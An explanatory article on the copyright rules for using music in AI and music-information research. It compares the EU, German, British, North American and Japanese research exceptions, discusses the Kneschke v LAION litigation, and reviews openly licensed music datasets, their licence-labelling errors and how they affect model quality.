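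The European Commission is still reviewing its copyright rules. The 2019 directive that created the two TDM exceptions provides for a review from June 2026, and the Commission has been consulting on copyright. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the CC licences, calls for a broader research exception and an EU register of opt-outs in *Key Issues* (2026), its list of points for that consultation. It would accept a levy to support freely available information but opposes giving owners an individual right to payment. GEMA wants European lawmakers to stop AI companies from escaping its claims by moving to countries with weaker copyright.

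### One track, several owners and a small budget

Suppose a university lab wants ten thousand recent pop songs to train a program that separates voices from instruments. The lab needs each label's permission for the recordings. It also needs permission for the compositions, and a pop song often has several writers with different publishers. Kobalt says it represents, on average, more than 35% of the top 100 songs and albums in the United States and Britain, but a deal with Kobalt may cover only one writer's share of a song. In the United States a co-author can usually grant a non-exclusive licence alone, but many other countries require all the co-authors to agree. According to MusicRadar, the Music Artists Coalition asked what would happen if co-authors did not all agree. The labels did not address this in their announcements.

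Many people who release their own music belong to no collecting society, and a society can normally license only the works that its members have entrusted to it. If the lab leaves these musicians out, its dataset will under-represent amateur and local music. Including them would require finding contact details for each one, which may take longer than training the model.

Price is a separate problem. A licence fee set as a percentage of income costs a university nothing if its model earns nothing, but GEMA's minimum payment would still apply to a free song generator. The large labels have made deals with companies that have paying customers or investors. A lab with a three-year grant has much less to offer them, and even a modest fee per track adds up over ten thousand tracks.

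Some legal scholars think that general licensing would also concentrate the industry. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the EU's highest court to be cautious in its first case on AI training, which a press publisher brought against Google. They warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which multinationals, mostly from outside Europe, rent out AI systems as a service, and that this would still not solve the problems of creators' consent and the division of revenue. The music deals support the concern about consent and revenue fairly well. The prediction about multinationals is less certain, since Spotify is Swedish and STIM's first customer was a small local company.

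Supporters of licensing can answer much of this with collective licences, which would let a lab pay one society instead of writing to thousands of people. EU law also lets member states extend a representative society's licence to musicians who never joined it, as long as they can opt out. That would cover the unrepresented guitarist, but it treats silence as consent, which is very close to what the 31 organisations object to when labels do it. India's plan would remove owners' power to refuse, so labs would not have to search for them.

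Rights holders could also give universities free or cheap licences, since a study of drum patterns costs them little. There is little sign that they do. STIM aims its licence at AI companies, and GEMA's descriptions of its generative licence and of PLAI mention no rate for universities or research. A lab might be able to negotiate one privately. But PLAI contains production music (written for film, television and advertising) and selected works from GEMA's repertoire, and GEMA supplies these only to customers. A lab that bought access would still lack much of the commercial pop it wanted to study, and it probably could not share the recordings with researchers who wanted to check its results.

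## The case for a research exception, and what it allows

Under a research exception, a lab that cannot buy the pop recordings it needs, or cannot share them once bought, might not need a licence. Many researchers and librarians think copyright law should let scientists copy any music they can lawfully access, whether or not its owners agree. They argue that nobody can study music at scale without copying it, and that the resulting research doesn't compete with the songs.

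*An audio-to-analysis pipeline with certified transcription for information-theoretic profiling* (Jalbert-Desforges, 2026) is an example of the kind of work a research exception is meant to allow. The study used software to turn piano recordings into notes and chords, then counted how often one chord followed another. Most of the music came from MAESTRO, a public dataset of competition performances. Recent composers were harder to cover that way, so the study added 111 commercial recordings by Max Richter, Nils Frahm, Philip Glass and two others. In their music, the frequencies of the chord changes followed a regular curve much more closely than in the older repertoire, with an average fit of 0.78 against 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Publishing this result seems very unlikely to reduce sales of the recordings.

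CopyrightUser's *Text & Data Mining* calls researchers allies of copyright owners, because research may produce software that makes a catalogue more valuable. For example, a good genre classifier might help a label find an audience for forgotten recordings.

Relying on consent would also distort research findings. If one large label refused, a study of chart harmony would omit that label's hits. And an owner could turn away researchers likely to find that its songs borrow heavily from older ones.

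### Article 3 of the EU directive

EU lawmakers largely accepted this case in *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). According to its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, any harm to owners from the research exception would be "minimal", so member states should not make researchers pay compensation.

The exception is Article 3, *Text and data mining for the purposes of scientific research*, which every member state must implement. It lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy material they have lawful access to in order to mine it for scientific research. It applies to the whole reproduction right, so it covers the label's and the performers' rights in a track as well as the songwriter's.

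Under European Union law, a research organisation is a university, a research institute or another body whose main goal is research, or teaching that includes research. It must also work on a not-for-profit basis, put all its profits back into research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A hospital that does research can qualify. An organisation is excluded if a company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results, as when a streaming company controls a music lab and sees its findings first. Heritage institutions include public libraries and sound archives, so a national archive could mine the records in its own collection.

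The exception covers people attached to these institutions, such as staff and students, but not anyone who works alone. Jalbert-Desforges is an independent researcher in Montreal who, if based in Paris, could not have used Article 3 and would probably have needed the EU's general mining exception, which copyright owners can opt out of.

Lawful access includes subscriptions, open-access material and anything freely available online. CDs from the university library clearly qualify, but streaming is less certain because being able to play a song doesn't necessarily entitle someone to save it. In GEMA's case against Suno, The Freelance reports, the Munich court held that Suno had no lawful access to songs it had scraped from YouTube by getting round download restrictions. Pirate sites probably don't qualify either. In a November 2026 opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar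 (2026), an adviser to the EU's highest court, considered the same condition in the general exception. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar concluded that people training models may not use plainly illegal sources, though the opinion does not bind the court.

Researchers must store their copies with an appropriate level of security. They may keep them for scientific research, including to verify results later, and the directive sets no deadline for deleting them. Member states can appoint trusted bodies to hold the copies. The general exception lets people keep copies only for as long as the mining requires.

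Owners cannot opt out of Article 3. The recitals state that the general exception, which allows opt-outs, does not affect the research exception. Owners cannot override the research exception by contract either, because Article 7 makes any contrary term unenforceable. Lawmakers added this protection because universities often had subscriptions whose terms could forbid mining. Raue (2019), in *Rechtssicherheit für datengestützte Forschung*, sums up the change as a right to read that now includes a right to mine.

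Technical locks remain a practical obstacle. Owners may protect the security of their systems, for example by checking users' logins, as long as the measures are proportionate. If a lock prevents lawful mining, the directive first lets the owner provide access voluntarily. If the owner does not, the member state must step in, even for on-demand services. The directive does not let students break the lock themselves, so anyone who needs the audio this term would do better to borrow the CDs.

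Article 3 also permits only copying. For joint research and peer review, the recitals refer to an older exception for non-commercial research that was optional for each country. National law therefore determines whether researchers at two universities can work on the same set of recordings.

### Germany's section 60d

Section 60d of the German Copyright Act implements Article 3 and adds a right to share. Researchers with non-commercial purposes may give access to their copies to a specifically limited group of people for joint research, and to individual outsiders who are checking the quality of the work. Access must end when the joint research or the check is over.

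A lab in Berlin could therefore put 10,000 tracks on a password-protected server for named partners in Cologne, and let a journal's reviewer rerun its classifier there. It could not post the tracks for public download or keep the partners' accounts open for years after the project. Section 60d also covers individual researchers who work non-commercially, so an independent scholar has stronger legal protection in Germany than Article 3 alone would give.

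Some uncertainty remains about how much of a collection researchers may share after a project. The German legal opinion *Text und Data Mining* examines whether scholars in the digital humanities may share at least extracts from their collections so others can reproduce the research. Extracts are probably less useful for music than for text, because a reviewer can check a word count on sample pages, but a few seconds of audio may not include the chorus that the software got wrong.

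### Britain's section 29A

Britain introduced its exception in 2014 and did not adopt the 2019 directive after leaving the EU. Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for "computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The analysis must be solely for non-commercial research, and the researcher must credit the work unless this is impossible.

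Unlike Article 3, Section 29A does not require the researcher to belong to an institution, so an unpaid enthusiast analysing drum patterns at home could use it. But it is stricter about purpose. Eligibility under Article 3 depends mainly on the type of organisation doing the research, and that organisation may work with companies. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* warns its researchers that the British exception excludes any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose.

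A researcher who transfers the copy to anyone else infringes copyright unless the owner has authorised the transfer, and the section makes no allowance for co-authors or reviewers. Using the copy for another purpose also infringes. If the researcher sells or hires out the copy, or offers to, the law treats it as an infringing copy for the purposes of that dealing.

As in the EU, owners cannot use a contract to take the right away, because a term is unenforceable to the extent that it would prevent or restrict copying that section 29A allows. Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, a researcher obstructed by a technical lock can complain to the government. This route excludes works that a service supplies on demand under agreed terms, so it is little use against a streaming platform.

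The *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014*, which created section 29A, also changed the older defence of fair dealing for non-commercial research. They removed its restriction to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, so it now extends to sound recordings. A researcher might use it to send a colleague a short excerpt that shows where a beat tracker fails, but sending thousands of complete songs would be much harder to justify.

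No court had considered section 29A when Rosati wrote about it in 2025, so it is unclear whether giving a supervisor access to a shared university drive counts as a transfer, or how much contact with a company makes research commercial.

### The United States and Canada

The United States has no separate exception for academic data mining. Researchers rely on fair use, and the statute lists scholarship and research as example purposes. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks non-commercial research is likely to be fair if the resulting system cannot reproduce parts of the works in its output. A genre classifier fits that description well, because its output is a word such as "reggae".

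But an American university has no general rule like Article 7 to protect it from restrictive contracts. If its library agrees to a subscription that forbids mining, mining the material may put the library in breach even if the copying would have been fair use.

Canada's fair dealing exception covers only the purposes listed in the statute. Research is one of them, and the Supreme Court of Canada interprets the term broadly. In 2012 it held that customers who played thirty-second previews in online music shops were doing research into what to buy. Counting the chords in Philip Glass's recordings is surely research too. But the copying must also be fair, and copying the 111 complete recordings in Jalbert-Desforges's study would be harder to defend than copying short previews.

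### *Kneschke v LAION*

The leading European case on research datasets is about photographs. LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an online image and a description of it. According to the court notice in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION took the links from an existing American dataset and downloaded the images in the second half of 2021. Software then checked whether each description matched its image. LAION kept the links and descriptions that passed, but did not include the images in the dataset.

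One of the downloads, from a stock agency's website, was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke. The agency's terms banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued to stop LAION from copying the photograph. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*, LAION argued in its defence that the copy was only temporary, that it was part of text and data mining, and that Kneschke had implicitly consented.

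The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under section 60d. According to the English headnotes in Pesch (2025), scientific research includes preparatory steps towards later knowledge, such as building a training dataset, and offering the dataset to everyone free of charge is a non-commercial purpose, regardless of how others use it.

Kneschke lost again on appeal in December 2025. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* notes that the appeal judges went significantly further than the first court by also accepting the general mining exception. They treated checking whether a picture matches its description as an analysis that produces information. The agency's ban did not count as an opt-out because it was written in ordinary prose. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*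 explains that, in the court's view, the software of 2021 could not interpret such prose automatically. The ban's wording made no difference to the research exception in section 60d, because owners cannot opt out of it, as heise online's *AI Training* points out.

*KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), a statement from the appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, describes the making of LAION's dataset as methodical, verifiable and aimed at later knowledge, which made it applied research. The exception applied even though companies could also use the dataset, because no private company had decisive influence over LAION.

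Rosati had criticised the first judgment, arguing that scraping the web indiscriminately may not be a scientific method and that a dataset does not in itself produce new knowledge. Rosati also noted that LAION had no formal recognition as a research organisation and that employees of a commercial partner held key positions in it. The first objection seems too strict, since much empirical science begins with collecting data that somebody else will analyse. The objection about the partner's employees is more serious. The appeal court addressed corporate influence, but a higher court could see the facts differently.

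That higher court is Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026), the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy, leaving open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas each of LAION's checks compared one picture with one text. LAION's lawyer called the project a textbook example of mining. The German statute supports LAION's position on this point, because it defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works.

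A final answer may take years. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges seemed ready to send questions to the EU's highest court, including some about the research exemption. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the federal court's decision. Until then, the Hamburg appeal judgment stands but is not final.

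A music team could follow LAION's method fairly closely. It might collect links to songs tagged "bossa nova", download the audio, use software to check whether each tag fits, and publish the links whose tags do. If the Hamburg court's reasoning holds, a German research organisation could do all this without asking the copyright owners or having to obey their opt-outs.

However, music differs from this case in two ways that could matter. First, LAION copied a preview that the agency showed to every visitor. The closest musical equivalent is probably the short clip that a music shop lets anyone play. Full recordings are often behind technical locks, so lawful access to them would be harder to prove. Second, the court found that copying the photograph did not unduly harm Kneschke's interests, but a complete recording is the product that a label sells, and a judge might weigh the copying of thousands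 of them differently.

### One student in four cities

The table shows what a hypothetical doctoral student could do in each of four cities. To train a genre classifier, the student copies 10,000 commercial tracks from the university library's CDs and from paid downloads without copy protection. A public grant funds the work, and no company is involved.

| City | Copy the tracks | Keep the copies | Share them with a collaborator elsewhere | Publish |
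|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | Yes, under Article 3 | Yes, stored securely, for research and verification | Not under Article 3, and only if another Spanish exception applies | Findings, code and a track list, but not the audio |
| London | Yes, if the research is solely non-commercial | Yes, but only for that kind of research | No, unless the owners agree | Findings, code and a track list, but not the audio |
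| Boston | Probably, as fair use | Probably, while the research needs them | Perhaps, with restricted access | Findings, code and a track list; posting the audio would be very risky |
| Tokyo | Yes, for analysis | Yes, for analysis | Yes, for analysis | Findings, code and a track list, and possibly the audio if only for analysis |

The student can do the basic research in all four places, but the laws differ on whether the student can share the tracks with a collaborator. In Tokyo the student can send them on a hard drive, but in London that would infringe copyright, so the collaborator would need to obtain the same 10,000 tracks and copy them again. A collaborator at another British university could rely on section 29A to make the new copies, but repeating the work would not benefit anyone, including the copyright owners.

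Even in Japan, an open download page would be legally risky, because visitors could listen to the files for enjoyment. A server open only to registered researchers would be easier to defend.

Tempos and loudness values are safe to publish everywhere, unlike spectrograms detailed enough for software to rebuild the songs. The trained classifier is probably safe too, because it has learned to assign labels and is unlikely to contain a song that anyone could extract. This would be much less certain if the student had trained a song generator.

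The answers would also change if a streaming company paid the student's stipend and expected to use the classifier. In London, the research would no longer be solely non-commercial, so the student could not use section 29A. In Barcelona, Article 3 could still apply if the company did not control the university or get preferential access to its results, because the directive allows universities to work with private partners.

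### Checking results without the recordings

The biggest scientific drawback of these rules is that other researchers cannot easily check the results. Jalbert-Desforges's study, for example, used software to isolate the piano in the commercial recordings before transcribing them, but not in the MAESTRO performances, which contained only piano. The commercial recordings also had no verified scores to test the transcriptions against. The gap between 0.78 and 0.46 may reflect how these composers write, but some of it could come from the extra processing. To find out, another researcher would have to process the same commercial recordings in different ways.

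The study identified its recordings with stable identifiers, which was as much as it could do. A reviewer could feasibly buy all 111 recordings again, though it would be tedious. Most unpaid reviewers could not buy 10,000, and some of the tracks will have disappeared from sale or been reissued in a remastered version with a different audio signal.

In October 2026 Creative Commons asked the European Commission to add to Article 3 a right to communicate the research datasets used for mining to the public, so that others can reproduce the research. It also wants a broad, mandatory research exception that works the same way across the EU and that neither contracts nor technical locks can override. It opposes any restriction on commercial research, so that universities can work with companies.

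A single rule for the EU would help a lab in Barcelona work with one in Berlin. The right to publish is harder to defend for music. If "the public" means everybody, a university could put 10,000 current pop songs online, and anyone could download them to listen. Such a collection would conflict with the songs' normal exploitation and so fail the three-step test. Rosati reads the present law as excluding any release of the datasets to third parties, including for training. That reading is right for the audio, but a list of links or tempos doesn't need an exception.

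Most reproducibility problems could be solved without a right to publish. The directive already allows trusted bodies to store the copies that researchers keep for verification. Such a body could run other people's code on the songs and return only the results. A critic of the piano study could then test a different transcription model without receiving an audio file. Germany's rule on giving access to individual reviewers would better suit someone who needs to listen closely to find out why a classifier confuses ska with reggae. Extending that rule across the EU would be a much smaller request than a right to publish.

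### When research data reaches a company

Rights holders worry more about companies using universities to obtain material they could not lawfully copy themselves. The current rules handle this reasonably well for audio files. A London researcher who gives a company copies made under the research exception infringes copyright. Article 3 does not let a university in Barcelona transfer such copies to a business partner either, and Rosati argues that it would not cover a partner that trained its own model on the university's dataset. The company would need its own licence or exception.

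The case for the exception is weaker for datasets of links. Under the Hamburg judgments, a non-profit can publish a dataset that companies are free to use, as long as no company controls the non-profit. Without a licence, a music company that used such a list could download the songs only under the general exception, so owners' opt-outs would still bind it. Owners therefore keep their legal rights, but the company saves the cost of finding and sorting the material, and owners may struggle to discover whether it obeyed the opt-outs.

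The rules work least well for trained models. If a Spanish university trains a song generator on commercial recordings under Article 3 and releases the weights for anyone to use, a company can build a paid service on them without copying any recordings. Opt-outs that would have prevented the company from training the same model then have no effect, and the copyright owners probably have no claim unless the model has memorised their songs.

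This weakens one of the reasons EU lawmakers gave for the exception. They expected it to do little harm to copyright owners because only bodies doing scientific research could use it, so they refused owners compensation. That expectation is reasonable for a beat tracker, but much less convincing for a university's song generator that ends up in a subscription service, where its songs compete with the ones it was trained on.

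British law is meant to control this through the researcher's original purpose. Mills & Reeve's *June copyright changes* suggested in 2014 that people may be able to use the results of mining commercially, but cited government guidance telling researchers to be scrupulous about whether their original purpose was solely non-commercial. A student who finishes a classifier and only later thinks of founding a company may therefore be able to use the model there. The student could not retrain it for the company on the same 10,000 copies, because section 29A never covered that use. If emails from the first year of the doctorate discuss investors, a court might conclude that the exception never applied.

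## The case for using only public-domain and openly licensed music

A student who had trained the classifier on public-domain music would not have to worry about those emails. The research could have been commercial from the start, and the student could share the recordings with anyone, including a company or a reviewer. For reasons like these, many researchers use only public-domain and openly licensed music, even where an exception would let them copy commercial songs.

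*Music Classification* (2021), a tutorial, lists four ways researchers deal with most music being in copyright. Some go ahead regardless of copyright. Others publish only measurements of the audio, or only the songs' identifiers. The rest use copyright-free music, which lets them freely publish the audio itself.

### Why researchers restrict themselves

Publishing the audio lets other people repeat the work. Stamatiadis, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *The Internet Archive Music Dataset*, point out that datasets that link to audio on other sites become harder to reproduce as the links break and the content changes. Large music models commonly train on private collections from licensing platforms, so if a new model does better than an old one, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from its design or from the music it trained on.

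A team without clear rights to its music may be unable to share the audio, as happened with *ArtifactBench* (2026), a collection of 828 tracks for testing software that detects AI-generated music. Many of the tracks came from Suno and Udio. The compilers could not establish a right to redistribute everything, so they released identifiers and instructions for rebuilding the collection but no new audio.

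Shared music also makes fair competitions possible. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which every team had to train its generator from scratch on the same 3,777 hours of CC-licensed instrumental music. The organisers disqualified anyone who added other music or the output of services such as Suno, a practice they called "data laundering". Academic teams could therefore compete on their methods rather than on the size of their private collections.

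Researchers also want to avoid legal trouble. Long, Novack and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2024), in *PDMX*, call public-domain data a natural alternative to the long process of licensing music. They also wanted companies to be able to use their dataset, which a research exception would not allow.

Some researchers would use only public-domain and openly licensed music even if the law allowed them to use more. Stamatiadis and colleagues acknowledge that the EU has exceptions for research, but write that training generative models on music without an open licence still raises "significant ethical concerns". The musicians in an open collection have at least chosen to let strangers copy their work. But many made that choice before song generators existed, and may not have expected their music to be used to train them.

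### When music is in the public domain

A researcher has to check the copyright in the composition and the recording separately, in each country where people will copy the track. For a dataset on the open web, that means at least the United States and the EU. The table gives the main copyright terms as of December 2026. They run to the end of a calendar year, except for the American date in 2067, so another year's music enters the public domain each January.

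| | Composition | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Free if published in 1930 or earlier. If published from 1931 to 1977, up to 95 years from publication. If written since 1978, the author's life plus 70 years, or usually 95 years from publication for work made for an employer. | Free if released in 1925 or earlier. If released from 1926 to 1946, 100 years from release. If released from 1947 to 1956, 110 years. If released from 1957 to 14 February 1972, until 15 February 2067. Later recordings follow the same rules as compositions. |
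| European Union | 70 years after the author's death. For a song whose words and music were written for each other, 70 years after the last surviving writer's death. | Free if released in 1962 or earlier. If released since then, usually 70 years from release. |

Scott Joplin published "Maple Leaf Rag" in 1899 and died in 1917, so the composition is in the public domain in the EU and the United States. The pianist Joshua Rifkin's recording of it, released in 1970, stays protected in the EU until the end of 2040 and in the United States until February 2067. A dataset could include Joplin's sheet music or the United States Marine Band's 1906 recording, but including Rifkin's would require permission.

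The same recording can also be in the public domain under one of the two systems and protected under the other. For example, anyone in France may copy a 1960 recording of a Beethoven sonata, but its owner can object to copying in the United States for another forty years. If a French lab posted the recording online for the whole world, Americans would still have no general right to copy it.

These rules have exceptions. For example, many American compositions from before 1964 lost their copyright early because nobody renewed it. A new arrangement of an old piece can also have its own copyright, so a recent string quartet version of Joplin's rag may not be free to use, even as sheet music.

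Because of copyright terms, a dataset limited to recordings in the public domain in both jurisdictions would contain almost nothing made after 1925. Researchers who want anything newer have to work with scores or find living musicians who have openly licensed their recordings.

### Five open collections

| Collection | Size | Source | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Music Archive (FMA) | 106,574 full tracks | A curated download site | Mostly CC, usually with NC or ND terms |
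| JamendoMaxCaps | 202,203 instrumental tracks | Jamendo, where musicians upload their own work | CC |
| PDMX | 254,077 scores | MuseScore, a site for sharing sheet music | Public Domain Mark or CC0 |
| IncompeBench | 1,574 thirty-second clips | One composer's website | CC BY |
| Internet Archive Music Dataset | About 548,000 files, or 34,800 hours | The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library | CC, as declared by the uploaders |

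*FMA* (2016) describes the oldest of the five. The American radio station WFMU ran the Free Music Archive and had curators choose much of the music, which the artists had released under permissive licences. The dataset's compilers downloaded the whole site and dropped 2,616 tracks whose licences prohibited redistribution.

*JamendoMaxCaps* (Roy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of instrumental tracks uploaded to Jamendo between 2014 and 2024. The team cut the tracks into thirty-second clips and used an audio-language model to caption each one, since generators are trained on pairs of sound and description. Most of the tracks lacked some details, such as genre or tempo. The team had a language model infer these from the ten most similar tracks, so some of the genre labels are educated guesses.

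PDMX contains no recordings of performances, so of the two rights, the one in recordings does not apply. Long and colleagues kept only scores that MuseScore labelled with the Public Domain Mark, meaning that the work was already free, or with CC0, a tool for giving up one's own rights. The scores would take about 6,250 hours to play, but many are versions of the same pieces, and removing near-duplicates leaves 102,635. The team also planned to turn the scores into audio with a synthesiser, which would give researchers new recordings they could use without a record label's permission.

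*IncompeBench* (Clavié, Turner and colleagues, 2026) is much smaller because it is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. It tests how well software finds music from a typed request, such as one for a fast song without guitar. Clavié, Turner and colleagues needed good, varied recordings that anyone could share, and Kevin MacLeod's catalogue was the only collection they found that met all their conditions without a lot of extra work. MacLeod composed and recorded more than 2,000 pieces and released them under CC BY. The benchmark has 500 requests, and for each one an AI model rated how well about 250 of the clips matched.

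### How the Internet Archive dataset chose its files

Anyone with an account can upload to the Internet Archive, and it has around 13 million audio recordings. Stamatiadis and colleagues narrowed these recordings down in six steps.

1. They searched for audio items that linked to a CC licence or had the words "creative commons" in their description. They then excluded items that linked to a BY-NC-ND licence.
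2. A small language model read the text attached to each item and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the item was to contain music. The team kept those that scored above 4, which removed many podcasts and radio broadcasts.
3. They downloaded the files, preferring lossless audio where it existed, and kept only those shorter than ten minutes.
4. They sorted the files by name and length, and treated neighbours whose lengths differed by less than two seconds as duplicates.
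5. They compared the artists and titles with MusicBrainz, a public database of music, to find files whose licences looked doubtful.
6. They cut the music into thirty-second segments and dropped the silent ones, about 2% of the total. This left 4.1 million segments, for which other models wrote captions.

The first step lets in some weak claims. An uploader might write "creative commons" about the cover photograph rather than the songs. The exclusion of ND licences relies on links, so it would miss an ND-licensed item whose only sign of a licence was that phrase in the description.

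The MusicBrainz step is meant to catch such mistakes. The software searches for the artist, allowing for small spelling differences, and then for the title among that artist's works. If the matching work has an ISWC, the code that identifies a registered composition, the team flags the file as very likely copyrighted. If only the artist's other works have codes, the team flags the file as potentially not CC. Files without a reliable match keep the licence the uploader declared.

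This is a sensible check, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. An ISWC can belong to a public-domain work, so the check might flag a musician's own CC recording of Bach. It would pass a fan's upload of an obscure band if nobody had registered the band's songs. The check also concerns compositions, so it cannot show who owns a recording.

Flagging a file does not necessarily remove it from the dataset. The flags are meant to let users be more cautious than the uploaders were, and the dataset's ethics statement makes users responsible for obeying copyright law in their own countries. A lab that downloads everything and ignores the flags gets little benefit from them.

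### When the licence label is wrong

Only someone who controls the rights to a song can license it. If a fan uploads a band's album and marks it CC BY, the band has licensed nothing, and a lab that republishes the album infringes the band's copyright. Good faith may reduce what the lab has to pay, but it doesn't normally make the copying lawful.

Such errors do the most damage to the main advantage of open music, which is that researchers can share it. A Spanish university might still be able to train on the mislabelled album under the EU research exception, but it could not post the album for others to download.

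After publishing PDMX, a dataset of musical scores, its compilers found that the copyright information on MuseScore's website sometimes differed from that in the score files. The conflict affected 31,221 scores, or 12.29% of the total, according to the dataset's release page, *PDMX* (2025). The compilers kept those scores because the public website listed them as free to use, but they recommend using the 222,856 without a conflict.

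That figure measures disagreement between two labels, so it isn't an error rate. Some uploaders may have changed the licence on the website and forgotten to update it in the file. Both labels may also agree and still be wrong, for instance if somebody transcribed a current pop song and called it public domain.

Licence labels on whole datasets can also mislead. Long and colleagues compared PDMX with eight other collections of digital scores and found that five gave no clear licensing information. Another, the Lakh MIDI dataset, carries a CC BY licence even though the presence of many copyrighted works in it is publicly documented. *Sound Check*, by Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, audited prominent audio datasets and reported significant amounts of copyrighted work. This doesn't show how many labels were wrong, because a song under a CC licence is still in copyright.

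Some datasets have free licences that cover only part of their contents. *M6* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes several music collections as available under free licences, including COSIAN, a set of Japanese songs that draws on Spotify. COSIAN's annotators could license their own notes about the singing, but probably not the recordings. M6 itself more cautiously provides only metadata for tracks from Spotify and the Chinese service NetEase.

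The same ambiguity can make a large collection look more open than it is. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) counts 345.4 million of its 366 million audio samples, or 94.4%, as having a CC licence. But its licence records come from declarations that may refer to annotations, metadata or code as well as to audio. Someone who wants to republish the sounds would have to find out what each declaration covers.

A further problem is that newer collections may contain AI-generated music. By 2024 anyone could generate a song on Suno and upload it to a sharing site under an open licence, and none of the Internet Archive dataset's six steps includes a check for such songs. A track like that would be open in name, but it would come from a model trained on commercial recordings, which is what Hsieh and colleagues tried to keep out of their contest.

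### How compilers can correct the labels

One remedy is to search the data for known recordings. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stability AI checked the training data for a model that generates sounds and short pieces of music. Much of the data came from Freesound, a site where people share recordings under CC licences. Software picked out the files that seemed to contain at least thirty seconds of music, and a content-detection company searched those for copyrighted songs. Most of the files the team then removed were field recordings with copyrighted music in the background. Someone who records a busy street, for example, owns that recording but not the song playing in a shop.

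The team compared the metadata of Free Music Archive tracks with a large database of copyrighted music and had people review the possible matches. They then kept only the 13,874 tracks under CC BY or CC0. *Stable Audio 3* (2026), the report on a later family of models from the company, describes a similar check of Freesound's music.

Matching the audio works even if the uploader has changed the title, but it may miss a new performance of a protected song. Matching names, as the Internet Archive team did, can catch the new performance if its title is accurate. A careful compiler would do both, remove anything suspicious and record where each file came from, so that it can be taken out if a musician complains.

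When two labels conflict, the safest choice is the stricter one. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of AI datasets in general, follows that rule. Its annotators also accepted a licence only if the creators had applied it to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. Under the same rule, PDMX would have left out its 31,221 doubtful scores from the start.

IncompeBench uses music by a single composer who also made the recordings, so the rights are much easier to check than they would be with thousands of strangers. However, the music is less varied, because even a very versatile composer has habits, and a test could end up rewarding systems that fit them.

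### Less music, and different music

The Internet Archive dataset has about 34,800 hours of music, more than the 20,000 licensed hours that Meta used for MusicGen, a widely used research generator from 2023. Open data is therefore as large as the training data of research models from a few years ago, but still far smaller than that of the largest current models. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen-Music report using more than five million hours, over 140 times as much as the Internet Archive dataset, without saying where the music came from.

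Suno and Udio disclose very little about their training data. *The Artist is Present* (2025) infers, partly from their ability to also produce stand-up comedy and sports commentary, that they probably trained on much more data than MusicGen did. This secrecy is common. Of the 105 entries in the tutorial's tables of music systems, 43 record only undisclosed, in-house or web-collected training data, and 20 record licensed or CC music.

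Open collections also contain different kinds of music. Electronic and rock are the most common genres in JamendoMaxCaps. Most of the genre-labelled scores in PDMX are classical or folk, and few are hip-hop or electronic, probably because so little recent work is in the public domain. The Internet Archive dataset's ten-minute limit may leave out a lot of jazz and classical music. *Machine learning for music genre* (2019) warns that FMA's lack of mainstream music could be a problem for systems aimed at the general public, such as recommendation services.

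Singing is an even bigger gap. JamendoMaxCaps is entirely instrumental, and Hsieh and colleagues had their contestants remove the vocals from MTG-Jamendo, an older collection from the same site. A team could train a good background music generator on this material but would need other recordings to train it to generate vocals.

It is harder to say how much regional bias comes from using open music. The tutorial cites research showing that non-Western genres make up only a small fraction of the hours in music generation datasets, and that models perform unevenly across genres as a result. That finding covers the field as a whole, so adding more Western commercial pop would not help, but adding openly licensed recordings from West Africa or South India might.

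Researchers sometimes have to guess how much open music differs from other music. *MADlibs* (2026), a study of how varied AI-generated music is, uses MTG-Jamendo as its sample of human music and assumes that commercial music is even more varied. This is plausible, but testing it would require access to a large commercial collection.

For some projects, the difference between openly licensed and commercial music matters more than the size of the dataset. A beat tracker can learn a great deal from recordings by unknown rock bands, but a study of harmony in chart music needs the hits.

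Sound quality varies too. Evans and colleagues identified only 55,314 of their 472,618 Freesound recordings as high-fidelity stereo, and their Free Music Archive tracks were compressed MP3 files. The Internet Archive dataset also includes compressed files where the uploader provided nothing better. Software that only needs to recognise a genre can probably work with these recordings, but a generator learns to reproduce their flaws.

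### Do models trained on open music sound worse?

The first good evidence came from Stable Audio Open in 2024. Stability AI, which had already built Stable Audio 2.0 on licensed music, trained a very similar model on CC audio alone. Evans and colleagues scored both models on how far their music was from real music, where lower is better. The open model scored about 97 and the licensed one 71. MusicGen scored 190, although it had also trained on licensed music.

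The open model did better on everyday sounds, scoring 78 against 104 or more for Stability AI's earlier models (lower is better). This is probably because most of its training data was sound effects and single notes from Freesound. Only 970 of the 7,300 hours came from the Free Music Archive. The model's weaker result on music may therefore be due more to the small amount of music in its training data than to the licences.

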